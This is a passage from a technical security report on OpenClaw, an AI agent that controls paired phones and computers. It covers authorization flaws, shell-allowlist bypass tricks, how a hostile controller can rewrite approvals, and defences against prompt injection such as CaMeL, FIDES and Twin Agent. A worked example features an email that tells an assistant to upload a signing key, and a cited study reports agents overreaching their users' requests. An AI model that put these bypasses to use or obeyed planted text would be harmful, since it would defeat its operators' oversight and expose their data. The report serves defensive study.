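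Operators can also approve devices with a chat command. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-33579* (2026), the code for that command called the same function without passing it the approver's scopes. The function apparently applied no limit when the scopes were missing. GitLab's *GHSA-f275-5h5c-5wg5* (2026) describes this as having "reopened" the earlier flaw, which OpenClaw fixed again in version 2026.3.28.

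The same release fixed a similar omission in the separate step that approves a device's commands. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-33577* (2026), an operator with few permissions could approve a device for permissions that the operator was not authorised to grant.

This approval step soon needed another fix. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-42426* (2026), the Gateway accepted the write scope in place of the pairing scope. The Gateway also failed to require an administrator for devices that could run programs, according to OSV's *GHSA-67mf-f936-ppxf*. This flaw mattered more to ordinary owners, because a phone's limited credential has the write scope but not the pairing scope. The two records list different affected versions, but both give 2026.4.8 as the fixed version.

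CVE-2026-42432 let a paired device reconnect with a longer list of commands, including the shell command, which the Gateway would accept without an administrator's approval, according to a copy of the advisory published by the security company Corgea. This defeated the purpose of approving commands separately. Version 2026.4.8 fixed this flaw and another in token rotation. OSV's *CVE-2026-42422* (2026) shows that rotation could issue tokens for roles the operator had never approved for the device. OpenClaw had repaired the check on the caller in March, but the check on the device was still incomplete.

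GitLab's *GHSA-xrq9-jm7v-g9h7* (2026) describes a flaw that the formula would not have caught. A device with a limited pairing scope could see and act on other devices' requests, although it could not exceed its own scope. The Gateway checked how much authority the device could use but not whose request it was. OpenClaw fixed this in version 2026.4.20.

Databases differ on how severe some of these flaws are. Most use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10 and has more than one edition in use:

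| Flaw | Missing check | First fixed version | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-32922 | Caller's scopes in token rotation | 2026.3.11 | 9.4 in NVD; 9.9 in GitLab's *GHSA-4jpw-hj22-2xmc* (2026) |
| CVE-2026-35639 | Approver's scopes for a new device | 2026.3.22 | 8.7 in OSV; 9.4 in Positive Technologies |
| CVE-2026-33579 | Approver's scopes in the chat command | 2026.3.28 | 9.4 in OSV |
| CVE-2026-33577 | Approver's scopes for a device's commands | 2026.3.28 | 8.6 in OSV |
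| CVE-2026-42426 | Correct scope for approving commands | 2026.4.8 | 8.7 in OSV |
| CVE-2026-42432 | Approval of commands added later | 2026.4.8 | 7.3 and 7.8 in the record of INCIBE, Spain's cybersecurity institute |
| CVE-2026-42422 | Device's approved roles in token rotation | 2026.4.8 | 7.7 in OSV |
| GHSA-xrq9-jm7v-g9h7 | Which device a request belongs to | 2026.4.20 | 5.4 in GitLab, whose text calls it low |

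The two scores for CVE-2026-32922 use different versions of the scale, and so do the scores in INCIBE's *CVE-2026-42432* (2026). NVD lists VulnCheck's score of 9.4 because NVD had not assessed the vulnerability itself.

The disagreement over CVE-2026-35639 is more informative because both scores use the same edition and differ only in the harm to other systems. The lower score is based on no such harm, and the higher one on serious harm. The higher score seems to fit a controller better, since a new administrator could use the controller to run programs on the paired computers.

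Even so, the critical scores probably overstate the danger to someone who runs OpenClaw alone. In each case, the attacker needed a credential with the pairing scope. OpenClaw now issues two kinds of phone credential, and neither has that scope without the administrator scope. The flaws matter more to a team that lets someone enrol devices but does not trust that person with everything else.

### Why the same error kept returning

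*ASTELD* (2026), a study that proposes a way to classify AI agents, places CVE-2026-32922 in the same category as the flaws that let websites take over the Gateway. It names OpenClaw's trust in local connections as the underlying cause. That trust explains why the Gateway silently accepted a web page's script as a new device, but not the flaw in token rotation, which occurred because the Gateway failed to compare two sets of scopes, regardless of the caller's location.

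Suwansathit and colleagues offer a better explanation. They found that OpenClaw enforced trust separately in each layer and at each place in the code that performed a sensitive action, instead of applying one policy everywhere. The Gateway first checks whether a caller may use an operation. The operation's own code then has to check the details, such as which scopes a new token will have. Developers can keep the rules for the first check in one list, but they have to remember the second check every time they add another way to issue or approve something. Most of the flaws in the table come from a missing or incomplete second check.

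Developers of the chat adapters repeatedly trusted names that senders could change, so Suwansathit and colleagues recommend one shared function for checking identity. The same remedy would suit credentials. One function would issue all of them and refuse any request that lacked either the caller's scopes or the device's approved scopes. It would need to handle requests that list no scopes carefully, because in CVE-2026-53852, according to Corgea, a re-pairing request with no listed scopes could skip the check on the caller. OpenClaw fixed that flaw in version 2026.4.25.

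Setup codes would need the same protection, because they lead to new credentials. GitLab's *GHSA-xr4f-mjxj-w6w5* (2026) describes how people with permission to chat with the agent, but not to manage devices, could create these codes. OpenClaw fixed the flaw in version 2026.5.4, almost two months after it first repaired token rotation.

Researchers may have found some of these flaws only because an earlier one prompted them to look nearby. But a later audit by the security firm Trail of Bits also found that OpenClaw sometimes failed to carry permissions through multi-step requests, and that some checks did not match the action that followed. The audit confirmed 24 flaws, two of them high severity and none critical, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), which summarizes OpenClaw's own account.

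### Rotation, expiry and revocation

OpenClaw sets short time limits on pairing, but its documentation gives no lifetime for the resulting device token. An operator should assume that a stolen token will work until someone rotates it or removes the device.

Installing a fixed version does not necessarily remove access that an attacker has already gained. Corgea notes that a device enrolled through the setup-code flaw kept its credentials until someone removed it. Operators who ran an affected version should therefore review their paired devices as well as update the software.

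Old credentials can also accumulate without an attack. A program that runs in a temporary container may create a new key each time it starts, which makes it look like a new device. When the Gateway silently approves another local device, it deletes older, unused records for the same kind of program. It doesn't do this for devices on other machines, because two of them could have the same name, so the operator has to remove those records.

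Rotating a token should also close any connection opened with the old one. Before version 2026.3.31, the Gateway left those connections open, according to GitLab's *GHSA-rfqg-qgf8-xr9x* (2026). A thief who was already connected could keep using the Gateway after the owner replaced the token.

Removing a lost phone as a node may not end all of its access. OpenClaw cancels the phone's device role, discards its approved commands and disconnects its sessions in that role. But if the phone also has an operator credential, the Gateway keeps that part of its record. Unless an operator also revokes that credential, whoever has the phone may still be able to direct the agent on the other devices.

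A single agent run can last 48 hours, so access may be revoked while a task is still running. According to ClawBeat's summary of the Trail of Bits audit, software should recheck permissions during long tasks so that revoking access also stops tasks that have already started.

All of these measures rely on the Gateway's database, which contains the pairing records and device tokens. If an attacker still controls the host, rotating a token may give the attacker the new one, so the operator has to secure the host first.

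## Authorising each command

After the model makes a tool call, the command must pass several checks before it affects the paired device, and any of them can stop it. The checks run in different places, and an attacker who controls the Gateway can remove the ones that run there.

### Five gates

In OpenClaw, a command takes effect only if all five gates let it through, so the effective permission is an intersection:

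effective permission = declared by the device ∩ approved by the operator ∩ allowed by the Gateway's policy ∩ permitted by the operating system ∩ approved on the device

The last set comes from the node host's own list of approved shell commands. Each set contains commands for one device, together with their parameters. If a gate doesn't apply to a device, as with shell approvals on a phone, its set contains every command.

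The device's declaration, the operator's approval and the Gateway's policy rely mainly on the command's name. That is enough for a phone command that fetches the latest photos, because the name describes most of what will happen. The shell command's name gives almost no indication of what the command will do, so on a computer the operating system and the node host's approvals have to provide most of the protection.

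### Which gates survive a compromised controller

The Gateway keeps the operator's approvals in its database and its policy in its configuration, so an attacker who controls the Gateway can rewrite both. The Gateway also checks each command against the list the device declared, but the attacker can skip that check and send an undeclared command. Whether the device runs it depends on the device's software. An app with no code for searching text messages cannot search them, but an operator should not assume that a device will reject a command just because the device did not declare it.

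The operating system's permissions survive because the phone or computer enforces them itself. On a phone, the owner grants them to the app. On a computer, they depend on the account that runs the node host, because a shell command can read whatever that account can read. After a takeover of the controller, the formula shrinks to this:

remaining permission = what the device's software can do ∩ permitted by the operating system ∩ approved on the device

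The approvals on the device count here only if the attacker can't rewrite them. In the running example, where one home server controls a developer's phone, laptop and build server, the gates give these results:

| Command | Gateway's checks | Device's checks | Normally | If an attacker controls the Gateway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search the phone's contacts | Pass | Pass | Runs | Runs |
| Search the phone's text messages | Fail | Pass | Refused | Runs |
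| Read the phone's location | Fail | Fail (switched off in the app) | Refused | Refused |
| Run a shell command on the build server | Pass | Pass (prompts are off) | Runs | Runs |

Only the setting on the phone makes a difference to someone who has taken over the home server.

Other agents have the same weakness. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of OpenClaw and three similar agents, including one built mainly for security and one that wraps an existing agent in a restricted environment. In all four, the code that controlled access to files ran with the same privileges as the code that processed input, so an attacker who took over the input processing would have needed no further privileges to interfere with the file checks.

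A check on the device can also fail if the controller can operate the device's screen, because the attacker may be able to click "allow". On a Mac, OpenClaw hides its approval panels from the agent's screenshots and blocks the agent's mouse and keyboard input while a request is waiting. According to OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*, as it stood in November 2026, these protections do not cover browser automation or other automation programs on the same machine. OpenClaw advises against giving an untrusted model unrestricted screen control when using approval prompts.

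### OpenClaw's editable approvals

The node host's list of approved shell commands looks like the check that should still hold if others fail. The device enforces the list, and the Gateway can't loosen it merely by requesting a more permissive policy. OpenClaw's *Approvals* describes the host's list as the enforceable source of truth.

But the same page documents a command that lets the Gateway replace a device's list. The Mac app, the node host for machines without a screen, and the Windows companion app all accept such edits. An attacker who controls the Gateway can therefore send a new list that permits everything, then send the command they want to run. Each edit has to include a fingerprint of the list it replaces, but this only stops two people from overwriting each other's changes. The attacker can use the Gateway to read the current list and compute the right fingerprint.

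To break the chain of three flaws described earlier, OpenClaw's developers have already blocked the editing commands on the ordinary route for device commands and now send edits through a separate one. Suwansathit and colleagues argue that remote changes to approval policy should need a separate protocol with a higher level of trust. OpenClaw's new route makes a stolen operator token less useful, but it starts at the Gateway, as the ordinary route does, so it does not help when the Gateway is hostile.

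A hostile Gateway may be able to run unauthorised commands without editing the list. When the node host requires a person's approval, the Gateway passes the request to the operator's apps and then forwards the approved command to the device, so it could presumably forward a command that nobody had approved. An optional setting also makes node hosts trust any program that an installed skill refers to, and the Gateway supplies the names of those programs.

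The Windows companion's policy is slightly harder to change remotely. If the policy is disabled, nobody can configure it remotely until the owner enables it on the machine. Once it is enabled, the Gateway can replace all of its rules.

OpenClaw's maintainers say the real boundary for shell commands is the Gateway's command policy together with the node's own approvals. A compromised Gateway can change the policy directly and the approvals remotely. To protect the approvals, the node host would have to reject remote edits, and the approval list would have to belong to a separate account so that a program run by the agent, even an approved one, could not edit it locally. With these protections, the operator would have to change approvals on each machine or through an administration tool that does not depend on the controller. That is a nuisance with ten computers, but reasonable for a build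 server that holds a signing key.

By default, the list has little effect because OpenClaw runs shell commands on paired computers without requiring approval. The maintainers regard approvals as guardrails that help operators avoid accidents, not as a way to isolate hostile users. OpenClaw's *Safer Than YOLO* says that skipping prompts makes commands fast, which suits trusted automation and programs already confined by a sandbox, but is too blunt to be the only good option for everyday use. The maintainers left the default unchanged when they introduced a more cautious mode, because they did not want to take the choice away from operators.

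This reasoning works for commands the operator asked for, but it is weaker for commands prompted by planted text.

### Filtering shell commands by their text

An operator who wants more control can switch the node host to an allowlist, which permits listed programs and refuses or asks about the rest. The node host then has to work out which programs a command will run by reading its text. Attackers have found several ways to write commands that do something other than what their text suggests. Suwansathit and colleagues examine three bypasses that OpenClaw fixed between 22 and 24 February 2026.

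One attack used a line break to hide a command from OpenClaw's parser. Inside double quotes, a Unix shell deletes a backslash followed by a line break and joins the text on either side. An attacker could write a dollar sign, a backslash, a line break and then `(id -u)`. The parser found no command in this text, but the shell joined it into `$(id -u)`, which runs the program `id`. An attacker could replace `id` with any other program.

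Another used BusyBox, which packs many Unix tools into one program and runs the one named in its first argument. When an operator chose to always allow a command, OpenClaw saved the location of the program. For some wrappers, such as `nice`, which runs another program at a lower priority, it could save the location of the inner program instead, but it did not recognise BusyBox as a wrapper. An operator who chose to always allow one shell command run through BusyBox therefore allowed every later one as well.

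The remaining bypass used an abbreviation. The `--compress-program` option of the sorting program `sort` names another program for it to run. OpenClaw blocked the option's full name, but many Unix tools accept any abbreviation that matches only one option, so an attacker could write `--compress-prog` instead.

All three worked because OpenClaw compared text while the shell and the programs interpreted it. Suwansathit and colleagues recommend a filter that follows the same rules as the shell. It would refuse commands with line continuations, look inside programs such as BusyBox, and expand abbreviations before checking them. These measures fix the known cases, but the filter has to match every rule of the shell and of each permitted program, because an attacker can exploit any difference. Environment variables can create more differences by changing which program a name refers to or making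 a language load extra code. OpenClaw's node host now ignores changes to the program search path and removes many such variables.

Even a filter that interprets a command's text perfectly does not check the code in the files the command runs. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains. OpenClaw lets an operator limit a program to particular arguments, so a rule can permit `python3 safe.py` and no other Python command. But if the agent can write to `safe.py`, the rule lets it run any code it puts there.

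Allowlists are more reliable for a program with a fixed location, few options and no ability to run other programs. The operator still has to check that the same program has no broader rule, because OpenClaw falls back to a rule without argument limits if one exists. The operator also has to check a separate list of "safe" programs. According to OpenClaw's *Exec approvals advanced*, this list is in OpenClaw's configuration, while the ordinary allowlist is stored with the host's approvals.

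### Binding an approval to what will run

A command can also change after a human approves it. Suppose the agent asks to run `release.sh` on the build server, and the developer reads the script, finds nothing wrong and approves. If another tool call rewrites the script before it starts, the server will run a version the developer hasn't read.

OpenClaw tries to prevent changes to a command after its approval. It ties the approval to the exact arguments, the working folder, the program's location and any environment variables in the request. For a script, it also tries to identify the file that will run, and refuses to run it if it has changed since the approval. If it can't identify exactly one file, it refuses to use the approval. The Gateway stores the approved plan and forwards it to the device, so a caller can't change what the device receives by editing the command after the prompt appears.

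OpenClaw describes the file check as best-effort. A script can load other files that the check does not cover, and a hostile Gateway could change the stored plan.

Since version 2026.8.1, choosing "always allow" approves a command only when it runs with the same arguments in the same folder. For a scheduled job on the Gateway's own machine, the approval covers one command in one job, and changing a single byte brings the prompt back. That approval lasts until someone revokes it, unless the operator sets an expiry date.

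*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a stricter form of binding. Its gate puts the proposed action into a standard form, then checks that the call, its protected fields and its effects are all authorised for that same action. These include effects that depend on how the receiving program interprets its input. This would address the gap behind the shell bypasses, where OpenClaw approved one interpretation of a command and the shell executed another.

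### What people approve

Binding guarantees that the approved command is the one that runs, but the person still has to make a good decision, and there is considerable evidence that people often do not.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of problems involving agents and files. Weak review by the user contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, sometimes to avoid answering hundreds of approval prompts in a session. In 31, the approval prompt did not give the user enough information, typically because it showed the command but not its effect on the files. The reports illustrate ways that review fails, but they can't be used to estimate how often it fails, because people who report problems are not a random sample of users.

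*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) gives more direct evidence from an experiment in which 113 people without professional software backgrounds supervised a simulated agent that sometimes went beyond their requests. Some approved each action, some relied on automated review by a model, and some wrote rules in advance about consequences such as spending money or deleting things. According to the summary in *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), the written rules blocked less overreach than either alternative. A person had explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions at the time.

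The experiment measured what people approved, not whether they read the prompts. Someone can read a prompt carefully and still not recognise that the action exceeds the task. For an operator, a prompt that people misunderstand gives no more protection than one they ignore.

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 about coding agents. Practitioners considered an action's risk, its scope and whether it fitted the task, but they reviewed less carefully when they were short of time or trusted the agent. The researchers warn that someone who repeatedly approves the same kind of request may be tired and may not have a stable preference. Software that learns from those approvals could permanently allow actions that the person approved only because they were tired.

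OpenClaw's newer "auto" mode is meant to prompt people less often and for more important decisions. Commands on the allowlist run immediately, and a second model reviews the rest. According to the November documentation, the reviewer can allow a single command of low or medium risk, refuse it, or refer it to a person. But the reviewer is also a language model, and the command it reviews may contain an attacker's text. OpenClaw instructs it to treat that text as untrusted and to hand the decision to a person if there is any attempt to influence it. This is useful but depends on the reviewer detecting the attempt.

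Prompts are also more useful if they describe effects. OpenClaw now lets the software that requests an approval add a summary, which might state how many people will receive an email and whether they are outside the organisation. The developer can judge this summary more easily than a line of shell code.

Some harmful results do not appear in any single prompt. A request to read a document and a request to send a message can each be reasonable alone, but together they can send out a document the user has forbidden sharing. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes a ledger that tracks where data came from and shows the reviewer what workflow the pending action would complete. In its evaluation, a monitor based on the ledger sharply reduced the number of unsafe effects that went ahead.

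### Permissions for add-ons and for single tasks

A controller could grant permissions to each add-on separately, as phone users do with apps. This suits plugins, which have their own code. An OpenClaw plugin that adds device commands can also add a policy for them, which the Gateway applies before forwarding a command.

It suits skills less well, because a skill mostly consists of instructions for the model. Pirch and colleagues point out that a skill does not fix a sequence of actions. The model chooses the tool calls as it runs, so the same skill can lead to different calls in different contexts. When several skills are in the model's context, the runtime can't reliably trace a call to one of them, so it can't determine which skill's permissions to apply.

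Some malicious skills also avoid using the agent's tools. Suwansathit and colleagues describe one that posed as a Yahoo Finance tool and told users to download and run a program before using the skill. Users who complied ran the malware themselves, so limiting the skill's permissions would not have stopped it.

A more promising approach gives the agent permission for one task and withdraws it afterwards. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) gives the example of a bank transfer. Under OAuth, a widely used standard for giving one program access to an account on another service, an ordinary access token can let an agent make transfers but cannot limit the agent to sending $100 to Bob. An extension to the standard can specify the amount and the recipient, but each call then needs its own permission, which is close to asking the user to confirm every step.

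For the dentist's appointment from the opening example, a task permission could let the agent read Thursday's events and add one event at three o'clock, and could expire after a few minutes. The stranger's invitation might still lead the model to request a contact search, but the gate would block it because the task did not include contacts.

Hagverdiyev (2026) measured how much this helps in *Compromise Is Not Consequence*. He wrote 128 scenarios involving files, calendars, email and payments, each with planted instructions to do something outside the task. Five small language models, run locally, worked through every scenario ten times. Whenever a model made a request after reading the planted instructions, Hagverdiyev submitted that same request under four kinds of authorisation, so differences in the results came from the authorisation and not from variation between the model's runs.

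With a broad token, between 8.9% and 37.8% of the decisions led to a harmful action, depending on the model. None did with any of three kinds of task-limited authorisation. The models made as many bad requests, 2,054 in total, but the limited tokens blocked all of them.

The zero follows partly from the definitions. Hagverdiyev counted a request as harmful if it went outside the permissions he had written for the task, and the limited tokens enforced those same permissions, so a correct check would stop every harmful request. The result confirms that the checks worked and shows how much damage a broad token would have allowed, but it does not cover attacks that stay within the task's permissions. It also does not show that the agents finished their work. After a refusal, one model made a safe next move in about 54% of cases, while another always did.

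Deciding which permissions each task needs is harder. Hagverdiyev wrote them by hand, which nobody will do for every message to an assistant. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that software can choose them, because an agent's task arrives as text that a program can read. Companies gave people permissions by role because nobody could revise them for every task, but that obstacle does not apply to an agent.

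But if a model writes the permissions, planted text might influence them too. In *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source*, Zheng, Zhang and Mao (2026) have a model draft short-lived permissions, which ordinary code checks against fixed rules before anything takes effect. They argue that text in a document should not have the same authority to choose a destination or widen access as the user's request has. In the dentist example, the software would settle the permissions before the model read the calendar, or at least prevent the calendar from adding to them. A vague request such as "sort out my week" would still produce broad permissions.

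The protection that task permissions give also depends on where they are checked. If the Gateway both issues and checks them, an attacker who controls the Gateway can issue any permission. For the protection to survive a takeover, the device would have to check a signature made with a key that the controller never holds, such as one on a separate machine where the operator confirms tasks. One version in Hagverdiyev's experiment tied each token to a private key, so that someone who stole only the token could not use it, but an attacker who controls the machine that holds the key still could.

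### "Return the free disk space"

The most dependable way to narrow a command is to replace it with one that can do less. Suppose the developer wants the agent to monitor the build server's disk, start builds and report whether they succeeded. The agent now does all this with the shell command. When the developer asks about disk space, the model writes `df -h /`. If planted text has steered the model, the model can add a second command that uploads the signing key, and the node host will run both if prompts are off.

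The developer could write a small device program that offers three commands and has no shell command at all. The names here are invented:

| Job | Command | What the build server checks |
|---|---|---|
| Return the free disk space | `disk.free` | The disk's name is on a short list |
| Start a build | `build.start` | The branch (version of the code) is on a list, and no other build is running |
| Report a build's result | `build.status` | The build exists, and the reply is "passed", "failed" or "running" |
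| Publish an update | None | The developer does this at the machine |

A request for free disk space now contains only a disk's name. The build server checks the name against its list and returns a number. A steered model can ask too often or ask about the wrong disk, but it cannot include a file name or a second command in the request. The program must not insert the disk's name into a line of shell code, since that would recreate the filtering problem.

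Starting a build needs more care, because a build usually runs scripts stored with the source code. Anyone who can change that code could make the build read the signing key. The developer should limit who can change the listed branches and keep the key under an account that builds cannot use.

With these commands in place, a model steered by injected text could reach six of the ten kinds of data in the example instead of eight, because it could no longer reach the source code or signing key. Someone with an administrator credential or control of the home server could reach seven instead of nine, as long as the home server has no other login to the build server. If the developer left OpenClaw's standard node host running on the build server and only removed the shell command from the Gateway's policy, the steered model could still reach only six, but someone with an administrator credential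 could restore the command and reach nine again.

The phone's calendar commands are already narrow, so the developer could limit them further with task permissions. The laptop is harder to restrict because the developer wants open-ended help with documents and email and can't list every job in advance. The developer could give the agent a command that searches one folder and require approval for anything that needs the shell. A steered model could still reach everything on the laptop if the developer approved the wrong command.

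## Keeping untrusted text away from the authority to command devices

Task permissions and narrow commands limit what a model can do when untrusted text steers it, but the same model still reads that text and issues commands in one conversation. An agent can instead give untrusted text to a model that cannot command devices, and keep that text away from the model that can. Kim and colleagues note that complex agents already use separate models to plan a task and to carry out its steps, which gives developers a place to make this separation.

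### One email and two models

Willison (2023), the software developer who named prompt injection, proposed the simplest version in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, which uses two models. The privileged model, or planner, takes requests from the user and can call tools. The quarantined model, or reader, has no tools, and Willison assumes that an attacker may control it at any moment. The runtime carries data between the two but never passes free text from the reader to the planner.

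Suppose the developer in the running example selects an email saved on the laptop and writes, "Summarise this email and put the meeting on my phone." The email proposes a meeting on Friday at three. Further down, it tells any assistant to upload the signing key from the build server. If an ordinary agent complied, the build server would run the command without a prompt. With two models, the request goes like this:

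1. The planner receives the developer's message and asks for the email.
2. The runtime fetches the email from the laptop, stores it as `$EMAIL`, and gives the planner only that name.
3. The planner asks the reader to summarise `$EMAIL` and to extract the meeting's title, date and time.
4. The reader processes the whole email, including the planted instruction. The runtime stores the two answers as `$SUMMARY` and `$MEETING`.
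5. The planner calls the phone's calendar command with `$MEETING` and asks the runtime to display `$SUMMARY`.
6. The runtime replaces each name with its contents, sends the command through the Gateway to the phone, and shows the developer the summary.

The planted instruction reaches only the reader, which cannot run shell commands. The instruction can still corrupt the summary or falsify the meeting's details.

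An attacker could also use the summary to steal data. If the reader had several emails to summarise, a hostile one could make the reader copy a password-reset message into the address of a link or an image. Displaying the image would be enough to send the data to the attacker's server. Willison therefore recommends allowing links and images only from approved sites. A persuasive summary could still lead the user to copy the data out by hand.

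Willison published the design without testing it and called it "pretty bad". It makes an assistant more complicated and less pleasant to use, and a single programming mistake that passes the reader's text to the planner removes the protection.

### CaMeL's plan in code

Google DeepMind's CaMeL builds on this design and repairs a flaw in it. As Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains, the planner turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted form of Python. For the developer's request, it might write this (the function names are invented):

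```
email   = read_email(selected)
summary = ask_reader("Summarise this email", email)
meeting = ask_reader("Extract the meeting", email, output=Meeting)
add_event(phone, title=meeting.title, start=meeting.start)
show(summary)
```

The planner writes this program from the request alone, so the email cannot add a step to it. A special interpreter then runs the program and records where each value came from. The email is untrusted, so `summary` and `meeting` are too. CaMeL calls these records "capabilities", but they are tags on data, unlike the tickets that Hardy favoured. The tags can also list who may read a value.

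Before each call, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy. The developer might choose these rules:

| Call | Rule |
|---|---|
| Read the selected email | Always allow |
| Add an event to the phone's calendar | Allow untrusted details if the event invites nobody |
| Send a text message | Allow if the number comes from a trusted source, otherwise ask |

The design also improves privacy, because the company that hosts the planner receives the request but not the email. Reading is easier than planning, so a smaller model on the user's own machine could read the email.

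*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) criticises the choice of Python because even the restricted version has features that make it hard to prove in advance where data will go, such as error handling that can redirect a program. It suggests a purpose-built language with bounded loops and simple conditions. It also explains what CaMeL adds to a sandbox. A sandbox that lets an agent send email will also let it email stolen data, while CaMeL can refuse a message because of where its contents came from.

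### Labels that follow the data

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, present a system called FIDES that also tracks where data came from, but its planner chooses one step at a time. Each piece of data carries two labels. One gives its integrity, trusted or untrusted. The other gives its confidentiality, which can be a list of the people allowed to read it. When the agent combines two pieces of data, x and y, the result gets the stricter label of each kind:

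integrity(x, y) = trusted only if x and y are both trusted

readers(x, y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

If Ann, Ben and Carl may read one document, and Ben, Carl and Dina may read another, only Ben and Carl may read a summary of both.

Two rules then apply to tool calls. A call with consequences can go ahead only if the agent chose it in a trusted context, and a policy can also require some or all of its parameters to be trusted. A call that sends data out can go ahead only if everyone who will receive the data may read it:

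recipients ⊆ readers(data)

Costa and colleagues assume that a model's output may depend on anything in its context, so an ordinary agent's whole conversation becomes untrusted once the agent reads the email. The first rule then blocks the calendar command. FIDES avoids this by giving the planner only a name for the email, as Willison's design does. It does this only for data that would make the context's label stricter, so the planner can still read trusted results directly.

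The developer might have asked, "If this email proposes a meeting, put it on my phone." The planner then needs to know whether the email proposes a meeting before it can act. In FIDES, the reader can answer a question in a fixed form, such as yes or no. The planner reads the answer. If it is yes, the planner asks for the meeting's details under a new name and passes them to the phone.

The answer comes from untrusted text, so the strict rule would still block the calendar command. Costa and colleagues therefore add the answer's type to its label. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit, a choice from a fixed list carries a little more, and free text can carry any amount of information. A policy can accept the first two types and refuse free text.

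The labels do not stop every leak, because someone who can observe which tools the agent calls may be able to infer something about the data that led to those calls. Preventing this would mean blocking most outward calls once the agent had read anything confidential, which Costa and colleagues consider too restrictive. Microsoft now includes FIDES in its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents.

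### Twin Agent's short hints

Hu, Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *Twin Agent*, let some free text through but keep it short. They describe an ordinary agent as a function π that chooses the next action, A, from trusted material T, untrusted material U, and the history I of the task so far:

A = π(T, U, I)

Strict separation removes the untrusted material from the planner's input:

A = π_p(T, ∅, I)

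A design such as CaMeL makes its plan, P, before the task has any history:

P = π_plan(T, ∅, ∅)

Twin Agent has two nearly identical agents. The Explore Agent reads everything, including the Safe Agent's history I_s, but cannot take privileged actions. At each step it writes a hint, H, and the Safe Agent acts on the hint without reading U:

H = π_e(T, U, I_s)

A_s = π_s(T, H, I_s)

The ideal hint would make the Safe Agent act as much like the undefended agent as possible. If D measures the difference between two actions and b is the limit on the hint's length, the goal is to choose H to

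minimise D(π_s(T, H, I_s), π(T, U, I_s)), with length(H) ≤ b

Instead of solving this equation, Hu and colleagues instruct the Explore Agent to pass on only what the Safe Agent is missing, and the software cuts or blocks any hint over the limit. The Explore Agent knows what the Safe Agent has already done, so it does not have to summarise everything it has read. For the developer's email, "Meeting Friday 15:00, budget review" would be enough.

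But the Safe Agent reads those words, and an attacker may have chosen them. The design relies on the observation that successful injections against the strongest current models tend to be long. A short injection also has to get past a detector that checks every hint. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that this gives no formal guarantee.

### Parallax's two processes

*PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) instead puts the boundary between the model and the process that carries out its actions. A single model reads the email and proposes every action, but it runs in a process that cannot access files or run tools. That process can contact only the model provider and a separate engine process, which checks each proposal and carries out those that pass.

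The engine applies fixed rules first. If they do not decide the case, it moves on to pattern matching and a trained classifier, then a second language model, and finally a person. The second model receives only the proposed action and its contents, not the conversation, so an attacker has less text to influence it with. If any check malfunctions, the engine blocks the action. It also labels sensitive data and saves a copy of a file before changing or deleting it.

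The engine resembles OpenSSH's monitor. A fixed rule could stop the planted instruction in the example by blocking access to the signing key, but the engine could not distinguish unwanted contact searches from wanted ones.

### Attack success and completed tasks

Most of the tests use AgentDojo, a benchmark with simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks and instructions planted in the data that tools return. Hu and colleagues also used 232 software bugs from SWE-bench Lite, with planted instructions in the bug reports, and 60 tasks from a benchmark called DecodingTrust-Agent. The table compares each design with an undefended agent:

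| Design and test | Model | Successful attacks: undefended → defended | Completed tasks: undefended → defended |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL on AgentDojo, tested by Hu and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 41.5% → 0% | 61.9% → 30.9% |
| FIDES on AgentDojo | GPT-4o | 152 → 0 | 84% → 50% |
| Twin Agent on AgentDojo | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 41.5% → 0.1% | 61.9% → 62.9% |
| Twin Agent on software bugs | GPT-5.2 | 97.0% → 0% | 61.2% → 62.5% |
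| Twin Agent on DecodingTrust-Agent | GPT-5.2 | 10.0% → 3.3% | 95.0% → 95.0% |
| Twin Agent on DecodingTrust-Agent | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 26.7% → 3.3% | 96.7% → 93.3% |
| Parallax on 280 harmful actions | None | 100% → 1.1% | Not measured |

The FIDES completion figures are simple averages over AgentDojo's four environments, without attacks. Costa and colleagues emphasise that FIDES completes 8 percentage points more tasks than an ordinary agent under the same security rules, which shows that hiding data helps an agent work within the rules. An operator deciding whether to adopt the rules at all needs to compare completion with and without them. With GPT-4o, completion fell from about 84% without the rules to 50% with them.

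FIDES reduces task completion less when the model is stronger. It completed 68% of the travel tasks with OpenAI's o1, compared with 41% with the weaker model, mainly because o1 was better at working with hidden values. Both models are old, so the reduction might be smaller with a current one.

How much usefulness CaMeL loses is less certain. Hu and colleagues tested it as a rival to their own design and cut its permitted retries from ten to three to save computing time. They put the original paper's result at about 35%, so the change explains only a small part of the fall from 61.9% to 30.9%. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls CaMeL's loss of usefulness on AgentDojo comparatively modest, which does not fit a fall that large. The result probably depends a good deal on how well the chosen model writes plans.

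The zeros for CaMeL and FIDES come mostly from their rules, so a more persuasive attack should not change them much. But they depend on correct labels and policies. Costa and colleagues labelled as untrusted every field that AgentDojo's attacks use, and nobody has such a list for a real phone. Their zero also means only that no attack broke the policy. They reviewed the apparent successes by hand and discounted some, such as a Slack message without a link, because the policy allowed the action.

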